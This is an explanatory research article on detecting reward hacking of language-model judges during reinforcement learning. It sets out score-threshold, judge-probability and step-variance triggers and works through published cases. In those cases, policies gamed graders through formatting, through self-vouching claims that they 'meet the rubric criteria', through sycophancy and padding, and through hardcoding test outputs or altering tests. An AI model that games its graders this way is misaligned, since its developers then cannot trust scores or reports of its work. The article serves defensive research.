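# Detecting reward hacking of language-model judges during training: score thresholds, judge probability and variance across reasoning steps

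## How a judge's grade becomes a reward, and what an anomaly trigger measures

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it produce answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A program can score arithmetic or code by comparing the result with a known answer or by running tests. Medical advice and essays can't be checked this way, so developers often use a second language model to score them. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the model that grades it the judge.

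A policy trained on a judge's grades can learn to give answers that exploit the judge's mistakes, gaining reward without the quality that the reward should measure. This is called reward hacking. The judge's scores rise while it happens, so the run looks successful to a developer who watches only the average score. An anomaly trigger is a rule that flags an answer, or a whole training run, for closer checking when a measured signal crosses a threshold. Candidate signals include unusually high scores, low judge confidence in its own verdict, uneven grades across the steps of one answer, and disagreement between judges. Each signal has its own literature, but no published study is known to compare them on the same data.

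### One training step

In each training step, the policy receives a batch of prompts and samples a group of answers to each one. The judge grades every answer against either a reference answer or a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually with weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a common form of the rubric reward. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, which gives a value between 0 and 1. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, and the answer earns that weight by avoiding the fault.

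Suppose the rubric for a question about mixing two medicines gives 4 points for naming the danger, 4 for advising a call to a doctor and 2 for stating the maximum dose. An answer that names the danger and advises the call but gives no dose earns 8/10, or 0.8.

The training algorithm then compares answers within the group. The usual choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which reinforces an answer in proportion to how far its reward lies above the group's average, commonly after dividing that difference by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers below the average less likely. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which sampled eight answers per prompt, gives the example of a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. The average is 0.675, so the six good answers are each 0.125 above it.

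Suppose one of the six answers says that "dosage matters" without giving a dose, and the judge mistakenly credits it with meeting the dose criterion. Its reward becomes 1.0 and the average rises to 0.7. That answer is now 0.3 above the average, while the other five, which are of the same real quality, are only 0.1 above it. The update therefore reinforces the vague answer three times as strongly as each of the other five.

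Grading against a reference answer is simpler. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), the judge outputs 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and that digit is the reward. A softer variant uses the probability the judge assigns to the digit 1 as the reward.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score $J$ for an answer into three parts:

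$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the quality the designer cares about, $B$ is the sum of the judge's biases that the answer triggers (such as biases for length, flattery and self-praise), and $\varepsilon$ is noise in the grading. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises over training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. Neither quantity is visible in an ordinary run, so Wang and colleagues added a known bias to a judge to track it separately.

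Optimization pressure falls on $B$ rather than $\varepsilon$ because a policy can learn to reproduce a bias but not luck. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed the difference with sums of decimal numbers, where every correct result was known and errors could be planted in the grader. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final performance. In other runs, the grader accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with it, kept most of its arithmetic intact and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, gives the resulting accuracies as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", against 85.6% with a clean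 grader. The policy did not adopt a planted word that worked only half the time.

The grader in that experiment was a program with artificial faults, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often real judges fail this way. It does show why a judge's error rate before training is a poor guide to what happens during training. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse in a case where the grader at first accepted very few wrong answers. The outcome depended on whether the policy could find the pattern and what it had to give up to produce it.

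The definition by Wang and colleagues concerns averages over a run, so calling a single answer "hacked" requires separately judging that its reward exceeds its quality. Researchers usually leave that judgment to a reference judge, a stronger or independent grader, which can itself be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, describe their panel of three frontier models as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. They also distinguish errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. If a rubric doesn't include conciseness, a judge can apply it perfectly and still reward bloated answers. A trigger based on doubtful verdicts would miss this problem because the verdicts are correct under the rubric.

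### Three triggers

A **score threshold** flags an answer when its reward $r$ is at or above a set value:

$$r \geq \tau_r$$

A score threshold can flag reward hacking because exploiting a flaw tends to score higher than honest work, especially early in training, when the policy shouldn't yet be getting full marks. This trigger needs only the scores that the run already produces, but it also flags excellent answers. In the medicine example, a threshold of 0.95 catches the vague remark about dosage along with every answer that states the dose.

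A threshold on the reward is different from a threshold on a suspicion score. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a monitor model reads each answer and uses a separate prompt, written for this purpose, to rate it from 0 to 10, with higher scores for stronger signs of reward hacking.

The **judge-probability** trigger flags an answer when the judge was unsure of the verdict it gave. If the judge assigns probability $p_k$ to each possible verdict $k$, the verdict is the most probable one and its probability is $q$:

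$$q = \max_k p_k, \qquad \text{flag if } q < \tau_q$$

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity to decide when to accept a cheap judge's verdict and when to turn to a stronger judge. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) treats it as one possible measure of confidence for the same purpose. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set a threshold on a judge's uncertainty, so that the error rate among the verdicts it does give stays below a chosen level. These papers address judge errors in general. Applying their methods to reward hacking also assumes that an answer that fools the judge leaves it near the boundary between verdicts. The "python" experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because training selects for errors that the judge makes consistently.

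The trigger needs the probabilities of the judge's verdict tokens (the units of text that a model outputs). If those are unavailable, the judge can state a probability in words, as Li and colleagues had ordinary language models do. Either number may be badly off. A calibrated judge that reports 0.8 is right about 80% of the time, but *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes judges as badly overconfident when their confidence is read from token probabilities. A judge that checks ten rubric criteria gives ten verdicts, each with its own $q$, so the developer has to choose whether to watch the lowest or some average. According to Zhang and colleagues, judges in open-ended tasks commonly write a critique before each verdict. The verdict's probability then depends on that critique, and after a confident critique the judge can put nearly all the probability on one verdict even where a second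 attempt would have produced a different one.

**Within-answer variance** requires a grade for each step of the reasoning. If an answer has $n$ steps with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and mean $\bar{s}$, the trigger is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(s_t - \bar{s})^2 \geq \tau_v$$

For scores between 0 and 1, $v$ cannot exceed 0.25. The trigger is based on the idea that an answer can reach an acceptable ending through faulty intermediate steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a check of 1,000 solutions to mathematical problems by the model Qwen3-8B, 350 of the 1,928 steps (18.2%) in solutions with a correct final result were wrong. This supports the idea, but it also counts against the trigger, because the model had not been trained to fool a step grader. Uneven steps are therefore common in ordinary work, and each solution that contains them is a potential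 false alarm.

If five steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, their mean is 0.74 and their variance is about 0.10. Five steps of smooth filler that each score 0.9 have a variance of zero, as do five steps that each score 0.2. The trigger responds only to unevenness. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead uses the mean, classifying a reasoning trace as flawed when its average step score is below 0.8. That rule would catch both the uniformly poor answer and the one with the low third score.

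Step scores come from a judge that grades each step or from a process reward model, which is trained to do so. Many systems merge the scores into a single reward and keep only that. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), the reward is the last step's score for one process reward model and the lowest step score for another, while *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the scores together. For the example above, these rules give 0.9, 0.1 and about 0.07. A developer who wants to use the variance therefore has to log the step scores before merging them.

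### Quantities that look alike

Judge probability is the probability the judge model assigns to a verdict. Answer likelihood is the probability it assigns, word by word, to the text of the answer, and it mostly reflects how familiar the wording is. Papers often report likelihood as perplexity, which is low when the likelihood is high. A judge can assign a high likelihood to an answer and still put the probability that it is correct near one half. But the two measures are related. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges, compared with human graders, gave higher marks to texts with low perplexity, whoever had written them. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), where a judge compared answers in different languages, the correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity was only about -0.3 to -0.4. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore records likelihood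 as a separate variable when it measures whether judges favour models from their own family.

Confusing judge probability with answer likelihood can reverse a trigger. A low judge probability is a warning sign because the verdict is uncertain. For answer likelihood, a high value is more plausibly the suspicious one, since familiar wording may have earned the bonus. *RLPR* (2025) uses another probability, with no judge involved. Its reward is the policy's own probability of producing the reference answer.

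"Variance" is even more overloaded. At least four kinds appear in work on judges:

| Variance across | Computed from | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Step scores inside one answer | Sound and unsound steps side by side |
| Repeated gradings | Several grades by one judge for one answer | A noisy judge |
| A group | Rewards of the answers to one prompt | Answers that the judge tells apart |
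| A batch | Rewards of all answers in one training step | Prompts of mixed difficulty, or a policy in transition |

Repeated grading is the measurement most easily mistaken for a test of honesty. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each and found that on average 13.6% of the verdicts departed from the majority. But grading the same answer again holds its quality and the judge's bias fixed, so only $\varepsilon$ changes in the decomposition above. Repeated grading therefore can't reveal that a judge always overrates self-praise. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested twelve judges on 2,377 student essays and found that averaging repeated grades made a judge's score more stable but not more accurate. On one set of essays, the judges' average severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.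 For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures agreement with humans separately from the spread of three repeated grades.

The policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward, so training depends on variance within groups. If that variance falls, the policy may have mastered the prompt, or it may have found a flaw in the grading that it can exploit every time. When Egashira and colleagues let their grader accept wrong results that were close to correct, almost every answer was earning full reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. Variance across a batch also depends on differences between prompts, so it can change when harder questions are selected, even if the policy stays the same.

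The score for a single step can also be uncertain. The process reward model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) outputs a score for each step and an estimate of how reliable that score is. An answer's scores can have zero variance across steps, because they are all identical, even when each one is highly uncertain.

### Recall, false alarms and rare hacking

Four numbers describe how well a trigger works. Recall is the share of hacked answers that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hacked. AUC, the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false-positive rate, summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that the trigger rates a randomly drawn hacked answer as more suspicious than a randomly drawn honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1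 is perfect separation. Li and colleagues report an AUC of 0.84 for detecting judge errors, rather than hacked answers, on pairs of answers in matching style. A randomly drawn mistaken verdict therefore had lower confidence than a randomly drawn correct one about 84% of the time.

In this literature, "false positive" can mean an error by the judge or by the trigger. Gupta and Joshi, and Mahmoud and colleagues, use it for cases where the judge credits an answer or a criterion that deserved nothing, which are the errors a trigger is supposed to find. A trigger's false positive is an honest answer that it flags as suspicious.

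Precision also depends on how common hacking is, which recall and the false-positive rate don't measure. Suppose a training step produces 256 answers, the number that Egashira and colleagues sampled per step (four for each of 64 prompts). Suppose also that 2% of the answers are hacked, and that the trigger has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

- Hacked answers: 0.02 × 256 ≈ 5.1, of which the trigger flags about 4.1.
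- Honest answers: 0.98 × 256 ≈ 250.9, of which it flags about 12.5.
- Precision: 4.1 / (4.1 + 12.5) ≈ 25%.

Three in four of the trigger's flags are false alarms, even though the trigger seems accurate on paper. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.6%. If hacking spreads to 20% of answers, the original trigger reaches 80% precision with the same settings. Triggers are therefore least precise when hacking begins, which is when a warning would be most useful.

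Whether 25% is acceptable depends on what follows a flag. It works well if a flag triggers an audit, meaning a more reliable check that takes more resources, because only about 17 answers per step need checking instead of 256, and roughly a quarter of those checks find something. It is much worse if a flag cancels the reward, because the policy would lose credit for twelve honest answers along with four hacked ones. In either case, about one hacked answer per step goes unflagged and continues to be reinforced. Most of this isn't visible in the AUC, which gives equal weight to all false-positive rates, including those too high for any developer to accept.

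The rates also change with the model being judged. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A trigger that performs well on answers collected before training may be applied to quite different answers 300 steps later.

### Flagging an answer and flagging a run

The example covered only single answers. A trigger can also be applied to the whole training run, to detect whether hacking has begun. This is easier in one respect, because weak evidence from many answers adds up.

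Without hacking, the trigger above would flag 12.8 of 256 answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. With 2% of answers hacked, it would flag 16.6, a difference too small to detect in a single step. Over 20 steps, the expected number of flags is 256 without hacking and 333 with it. The standard deviation is about 16, so the excess is nearly five standard deviations. This calculation optimistically assumes that flags are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on answers to the same prompt. If flags were equally correlated in groups of four, the excess would shrink to about three standard deviations. That is still a usable signal if the developer knows the normal rate of flags and that rate hasn't drifted for reasons other than hacking.

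Some signals exist only at the level of the run. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) includes a detector that computes an anomaly score from ten statistics of the reward, including its mean, its variance and the number of sudden jumps. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds the 90th percentile of scores in its training data, so by construction about a tenth of that data lies beyond the threshold. Mahmoud and colleagues derive another run-level signal from the policy's own probabilities, without a judge. A developer can use such signals to decide whether to stop a run or return to an earlier checkpoint, but not to identify which of the 256 answers should lose its reward.

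## Two training runs in which poor answers earned full marks

Jinyan Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes an unintended case of reward hacking. Su trained four language models, each on four mixtures of rewards, to decline unanswerable questions without losing their other abilities. In 12 of these 16 runs, some or all of the reward came from OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The model being trained answered questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The judge compared each answer with the reference answer, using the long grading prompt that OpenAI wrote for SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. An answer that the judge labelled correct earned 1, and anything else earned 0.

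Su tracked progress on 150 questions from HotpotQA and 150 from SimpleQA, again with GPT-4o as the judge. No run trained on SimpleQA. Fifteen runs looked normal. In the sixteenth, Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA alone, and its scores barely moved for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers judged correct rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA. The rise on SimpleQA was stranger, because training on HotpotQA shouldn't teach a model the unrelated facts needed to answer SimpleQA questions.

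### A formatting style that passed for correct answers

Su first checked whether each answer contained the reference answer or its significant words.

| Policy | Test questions | Judged correct | Contains the reference | Judged correct, but reference absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 8.0% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 6.7% | 85% |
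| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 16.0% | about 74% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

The last column is a share of the answers judged correct, and the other two are shares of all 150. On SimpleQA, the judge accepted 47 answers from the suspect policy, and about 40 of them lacked the reference answer. (The post's summary gives the share of accepted answers that contained the reference as 6.7%, but by its own table the share is about 15%.) The table describes the end of training, and Su doesn't explain why it shows 31.3% accepted when the training curve had reached about 95%. String matching misses paraphrases and accepts answers that mention the right name in passing, but it would have to be wrong about most of those 40 answers to change the diagnosis.

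Next, Su had the judge grade the same answers five times. It accepted 32–34% of SimpleQA answers each time, and gave 95–97% of individual answers the same grade every time. Under the earlier decomposition, this rules out noise and points to bias.

The judge's bias seemed to be toward the style of the answers. On HotpotQA, 59% of them contained headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. They were also longer. To test whether this style could affect the judge's grades, Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullet points to answers from several policies without changing their content, then graded them again. Acceptance of the untrained model's SimpleQA answers rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Acceptance of the suspect policy's HotpotQA answers fell from 50.7% to 46.7%. Su takes this drop as a sign that the policy had already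 found the style most likely to be accepted.

The reformatting test is good evidence that the judge favours formatted answers, but weaker evidence for the second claim. On SimpleQA, reformatting raised the suspect policy's scores by 10 points, about as much as it raised the other policies' scores. The suspect policy's answers stopped gaining on both sets only when a different model did the reformatting. Su also does not report how often the rewritten answers matched the reference, so the reformatting model may have corrected a few of them.

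Su then replaced the judge's prompt with five lines asking whether the answer was semantically equivalent to the reference. Su also lowered the judge's temperature from 0.5 to 0 and its output limit from ten tokens to four. Su has since trained "many more" configurations without seeing the problem again. This is encouraging, but several settings changed at once, and Su doesn't report rerunning the configuration that failed. Only one of the 12 runs with the old judge had gone wrong. At that rate, 20 further runs would all avoid the problem about 18% of the time.

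Neither a reference answer nor a strong judge prevented the exploit. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes an earlier unplanned collapse in which the judge also had reference answers. It found that models including GPT-4o could accept empty openers such as "Solution" as correct. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used the SimpleQA prompt and GPT-4o for its own training reward, warns that less capable judges may accept long wrong answers, but GPT-4o itself accepted them in Su's run.

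### Why one run found the flaw

Su doesn't explain why Qwen3-4B found the style while Qwen3-8B, with the same data and judge, did not. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a likely mechanism. They planted 14 known exploits in a small model's starting behaviour at chosen frequencies, then trained it on mathematics with pass/fail judges. In all 12 of their main runs where exploitation occurred, the first exploit to take over had the highest product of two rates: how often the policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Even a serious flaw in the judge therefore stays harmless if the policy almost never produces the answers that exploit it.

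The size of each reward matters too. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each gets about 0.35. On hard prompts, an exploit is often the only answer that earns any reward, so the update reinforces it strongly. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard prompts, where accepted answers had average advantages of 1.7 to 2.0 early in training, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy prompts. Each exploit that took over had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. A similar build-up could explain Su's 400 quiet steps, though Su didn't count how often the style appeared before the jump.

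### What the triggers could have seen in Su's run

A score threshold is useless on single answers here because a pass/fail reward has no extreme values, so a threshold of 1 flags every answer the judge accepts. On the SimpleQA sample, it flags 47 answers, about 40 of them justifiably, which looks like excellent precision. On the untrained model's answers, the same rule flags eight, only one of them justifiably. The average score did indicate a problem, with the help of 15 comparison runs and a test set on which the policy should not have improved.

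Su doesn't report the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to its verdicts, so we can't tell whether they were lower for the hacked answers. The five regrades do limit how low they could have been. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the verdict probabilities and rescales them. With two possible verdicts, one with a probability of 0.8 would come up five times in a row about 74% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.9 about 94% of the time. If the regrades used that temperature, most verdicts probably had a probability of around 0.9 or more. The 95–97% figure also covers rejected answers, but at most seven or eight SimpleQA answers can have received mixed grades. Even if all of these were among the 40 or so accepted without the reference, more than 30 of those accepted answers got the same verdict every time.

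Such stability isn't suspicious in itself. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, a rubric judge graded ten fixed solutions ten times each, and its verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983.

Within-answer variance can't be assessed, because the judge gave one verdict per answer and nobody graded the steps. A step grader could have scored parts of the hacked answers separately, such as the invented context and the final answer. Whether those scores would have differed depends on whether the step grader also favored formatting.

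### Answers that vouched for themselves

The second case comes from training on rubrics. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Wang and colleagues who proposed the decomposition) compared two ways of preparing a model for this training. In the first, the model learned to reproduce complete answers written by a larger teacher model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on them. Reinforcement learning followed in both cases, with eight answers per prompt and Qwen3-32B as the judge, which returned true or false for each criterion without an explanation.

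On a set of science questions, the model that had copied the teacher's answers began to describe good answers instead of writing them. When asked to derive a probability distribution from physics, it wrote that the derivation was complete, that each section was clearly labelled and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer 1.000 and gave the other model's answer to the same question, which contained actual formulas, 0.648.

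Wang, Shi and colleagues searched for such claims by matching keywords and phrases. At step 600 the filter flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers (75.2%) from the first model and 1.7% from the second. They then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers, giving no credit for claims alone and quoting supporting text for each content criterion. A final check removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading or only asked for an answer.

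| Scoring of the first model's 4,096 answers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| After regrading | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

Only flagged answers could lose credit, so they lost an average of about 0.57 each. The corrected mean may be too high, because hacked answers that the filter missed kept their old scores. It may also be too low if the new instructions make the judge too harsh on honest answers. The second model is a weak control for this. Its mean fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the judge regraded so few of its answers that those answers lost an average of roughly 0.3 each.

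The results were milder in a separate test, where GPT-4o-mini graded every answer under similar rules. It gave 0.815 to a 7-billion-parameter model prepared the first way and 0.829 to its counterpart. The test used a different judge and may have used models from other training steps, so it doesn't contradict the regrading. Still, 0.404 is the result for one checkpoint under one strict grader and shouldn't be read as the usual outcome of this kind of training.

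Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the teacher's own answers contained claims of compliance, which the student copied and the judge then rewarded. That would fit the account by Lyu and colleagues, since copying raises the frequency of a pattern the judge already accepts. Policies had already learned a similar exploit in *AdvancedIF* (2025), where an answer earned its reward only by meeting every criterion. They added lines such as "all instructions are followed". *AdvancedIF* reports that adding two criteria to every rubric, one penalizing verbose self-evaluation and one penalizing cut-off endings, fully solved the problem in its experiments, but it gives no detection rates. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for cases where the judge gives high criterion scores to empty assurances when the required content is absent.

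Phrase matching can detect an exploit only if somebody already knows the phrases. When Wang, Shi and colleagues told the teacher to write a complete answer and dropped the instruction to maximize the score, the policy developed a different exploit. It wrote outlines that told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" without providing one. To detect this, the researchers needed a new rule, which flagged answers with at least five bullet points beginning with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896 the rule flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. The researchers warn that the rule also flags legitimate step-by-step advice.

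The score threshold performs worst of the three triggers in this case. The honest model had the higher mean score, so a developer looking for suspiciously high averages would have investigated the wrong run. The paper doesn't report how many of the full-credit answers lost credit on regrading, so the recall and false-positive rate of a threshold on single answers can't be calculated.

The paper doesn't report the judge's probabilities, so we can't tell whether they would have exposed the poor answers. The judge answered each criterion with only true or false, so its probabilities would have been easy to record, and there was no written critique to push them towards certainty. Many verdicts changed when the judge was given new instructions, but that doesn't show the original verdicts were uncertain. There were no step scores either. An outline consists of similar bullet points, so a step grader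 might well have given them all similar scores, leaving the variance near zero.

### Scores at the ceiling

By step 600, all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the first model's groups. The policy learns nothing from the rubric in these groups, even if only one of the eight answers is honest. Only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, can favour one answer over another.

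Very high scores are also common in runs that may be healthy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) measured 32,653 groups of answers during training and found that 24.5% had no spread in scores. In 95.5% of those, every answer scored at least 0.8. According to the paper, the policy had learned to satisfy the criteria, so the rubric no longer distinguished between its answers. In 75.4% of all groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have flagged at least three quarters of the answers. That share was already 74.4% around step 50, which weakens the idea that high scores early in training are a warning sign.

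Grading answers one at a time is part of the problem. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, counted how often judges gave the maximum score on seven test sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it to 28–64% of translations graded singly and to 22–40% when it compared several translations of the same sentence. For DeepSeek-R1, the ranges were 19–47% and 3–13%. In one example, a judge grading singly gave 10 out of 10 to both "25% off" and "75% off" as translations of a Chinese phrase that means "25% off". When it compared the two, it gave "75% off" 1 out of 10.

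The same paper includes a run in which a near-maximum reward did coincide with hacking. The reward model graded each translation on its own, and the reward came close to its maximum early in training. The policy had learned to answer in English when the task called for another language. A separate judge's score for translations from English into languages other than Chinese fell from 65.7 before this training to 8.2 after it, while its score for translations from Chinese into English rose from 85.5 to 89.0.

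## A score threshold tested: honest and hacked answers above 0.85

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, counted the honest and hacked answers that scored above 0.85. They concluded that the score can't separate the two groups. However, most answers above 0.85 were hacked for all three exploits they studied, which seems to favour a score threshold.

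The scores came from a learned reward model rather than a prompted judge like those discussed so far. A learned reward model is a language model trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. It has no written criteria and outputs one number per answer, without an explanation. The three exploits were sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), length bias (padding) and code gaming (hardcoding the outputs that tests expect, or altering the tests).

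### Training a model to find exploits

The method has two stages. In the first, the reward model stays fixed while two other models train against each other. One is a language model, the Hacker, which learns to earn high scores without being caught. The other is a small neural network, the Auditor. It takes the reward model's internal activations for an answer, just before the layer that turns them into a score, and outputs the probability $A$ that the answer is genuine. Apart from a penalty for drifting from its starting point, the Hacker's reward is

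$$R + 0.5\log A$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. An answer with $A = 0.9$ loses about 0.05, and one with $A = 0.1$ loses about 1.15.

The Auditor needs examples of honest and hacked answers. Beigi and colleagues took the honest ones from the preferred answers in the human preference data and the hacked ones from the Hacker. Because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers might be good, they selected only those that met two conditions. The answer had to score higher than the preferred answer to the same prompt, and in the reward model's activations, its difference from the rejected answer had to be unlike the preferred answer's.

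In the second stage, the Auditor is frozen and a new policy trains on a reduced reward:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ was 2 for sycophancy and length bias and 3 for code gaming. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer that scores 0.9 keeps a reward of 0.71 if $A = 0.89$, but only 0.04 if $A = 0.21$. The formula works only with positive scores, because if a reward model gives a hacked answer −2, multiplying by a small $A$ raises the reward towards zero. Rubric rewards between 0 and 1 avoid this problem.

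### How 99% precision can be uninformative

Suppose a developer had flagged every answer above 0.85 in the samples that Beigi and colleagues counted. The precision follows directly from the counts:

| Exploit | Honest answers above 0.85 | Hacked answers above 0.85 | Precision of flagging them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 32 | 74 | 70% |
| Length bias | 10 | 109 | 92% |
| Code gaming | 2 | 303 | 99% |

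These figures are much better than the 25% in the earlier worked example, but the share of hacked answers in the sample affects them as much as the trigger does:

$$\frac{\text{hacked answers flagged}}{\text{honest answers flagged}} = \frac{\text{hacked answers}}{\text{honest answers}} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

The 99% for code gaming could mean that hacked answers are much more likely than honest ones to score above 0.85, or just that the sample held few honest answers. Beigi and colleagues give no counts below 0.85, so neither recall nor the false-positive rate can be calculated. Early in a run, the same threshold could have much lower precision. If 2% of answers are hacked and hacked answers are three times as likely as honest ones to score above 0.85, only about 6% of the answers above the threshold are hacked.

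In a second test, Beigi and colleagues removed the effect of the mixture by using 500 honest and 500 hacked answers, all scoring above 0.85. Flagging every answer above 0.85 then has a precision of 50%, the same as guessing. Raising the threshold wouldn't obviously help, because the honest answers scored slightly higher on average, 0.91 against 0.89. The test included no lower scores, so it can't show whether a score above 0.85 is more suspicious than one below it.

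False alarms can also distort training. If the developer sets the reward for flagged answers to zero, a flagged honest answer that scored 0.9 gets less reward than an unflagged one that scored 0.6, and training favours the weaker answer. Even at 99% precision, the honest answers lost this way are among the most useful for training the policy.

### What the Auditor added

On the balanced test, the Auditor gave honest answers an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine, and hacked answers 0.21. GPT-4, which classified the same answers from their text alone, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. But the honest answers came from the preference data, so some of the Auditor's success may reflect who wrote the text. An honest answer from a policy midway through training could look different.

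The Auditor's AUC was 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length bias and 0.84 for code gaming. Beigi and colleagues also report error rates of 4.4–8.6%, but don't say whether a "false positive" is a flagged honest answer or a missed exploit. The two error rates for sycophancy, 6.8% and 8.6%, would require an AUC of at least 0.85, whatever the shape of the ROC curve. That is above the reported 0.82, so the AUCs and error rates can't describe the same test answers. The AUCs give the more cautious estimate of the Auditor's performance.

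The Auditor also worked poorly on exploits it wasn't trained on. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on sycophancy and tested it on length bias, or the reverse, the AUC was 0.75–0.77. When they trained it on code gaming and tested it on either of the other two, or the reverse, the AUC fell to 0.55–0.62, which at the low end is little better than guessing.

Reducing the reward did curb hacking in training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

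| Measure | Before training | Ordinary reward | Retrained reward model | Reward reduced by the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Coding tasks gamed | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

In some runs, Beigi and colleagues used the Hacker's answers to retrain the reward model, then trained without the Auditor. That alone gave 64% to 85% of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from finding the exploits. The Auditor's clearest extra contribution was to helpfulness, which in the sycophancy runs was 78.6 with the Auditor, 70.4 with the retrained reward model and 79.2 with the ordinary reward. Code gaming was still almost five times as common as before training.

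Reducing the reward worked because, above 0.85, honest answers kept 79–82% of their reward and hacked answers kept only 5–7%. Clipping the reward at 0.85 would affect the two groups almost equally. At the average scores in the balanced test, an honest answer would keep about 93% of its reward and a hacked one about 96%. Beigi and colleagues argue on similar grounds that clipping can't separate the groups, but they didn't train a policy with clipped rewards.

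### From a reward model to a prompted judge

The arithmetic of precision applies to any grader, but a threshold of 0.85 doesn't transfer from one grader to another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the gap between a measured reward and the true one changes with the units and zero point of the measurement, so comparing gaps across unrelated benchmarks requires calibration. On a rubric with five equally weighted criteria, the only possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so an answer needs full marks to score above 0.85. With ten equally weighted criteria, an answer can miss one and still score 0.9.

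The Auditor is harder to transfer. It needs the reward model's activations, which a developer can't read when the judge is a commercial model available only through an API. A developer can read an open-weight judge's activations, but Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor only on reward models. GPT-4's results on the balanced test are more relevant, because a second model that reads only the text can check answers from any judge.

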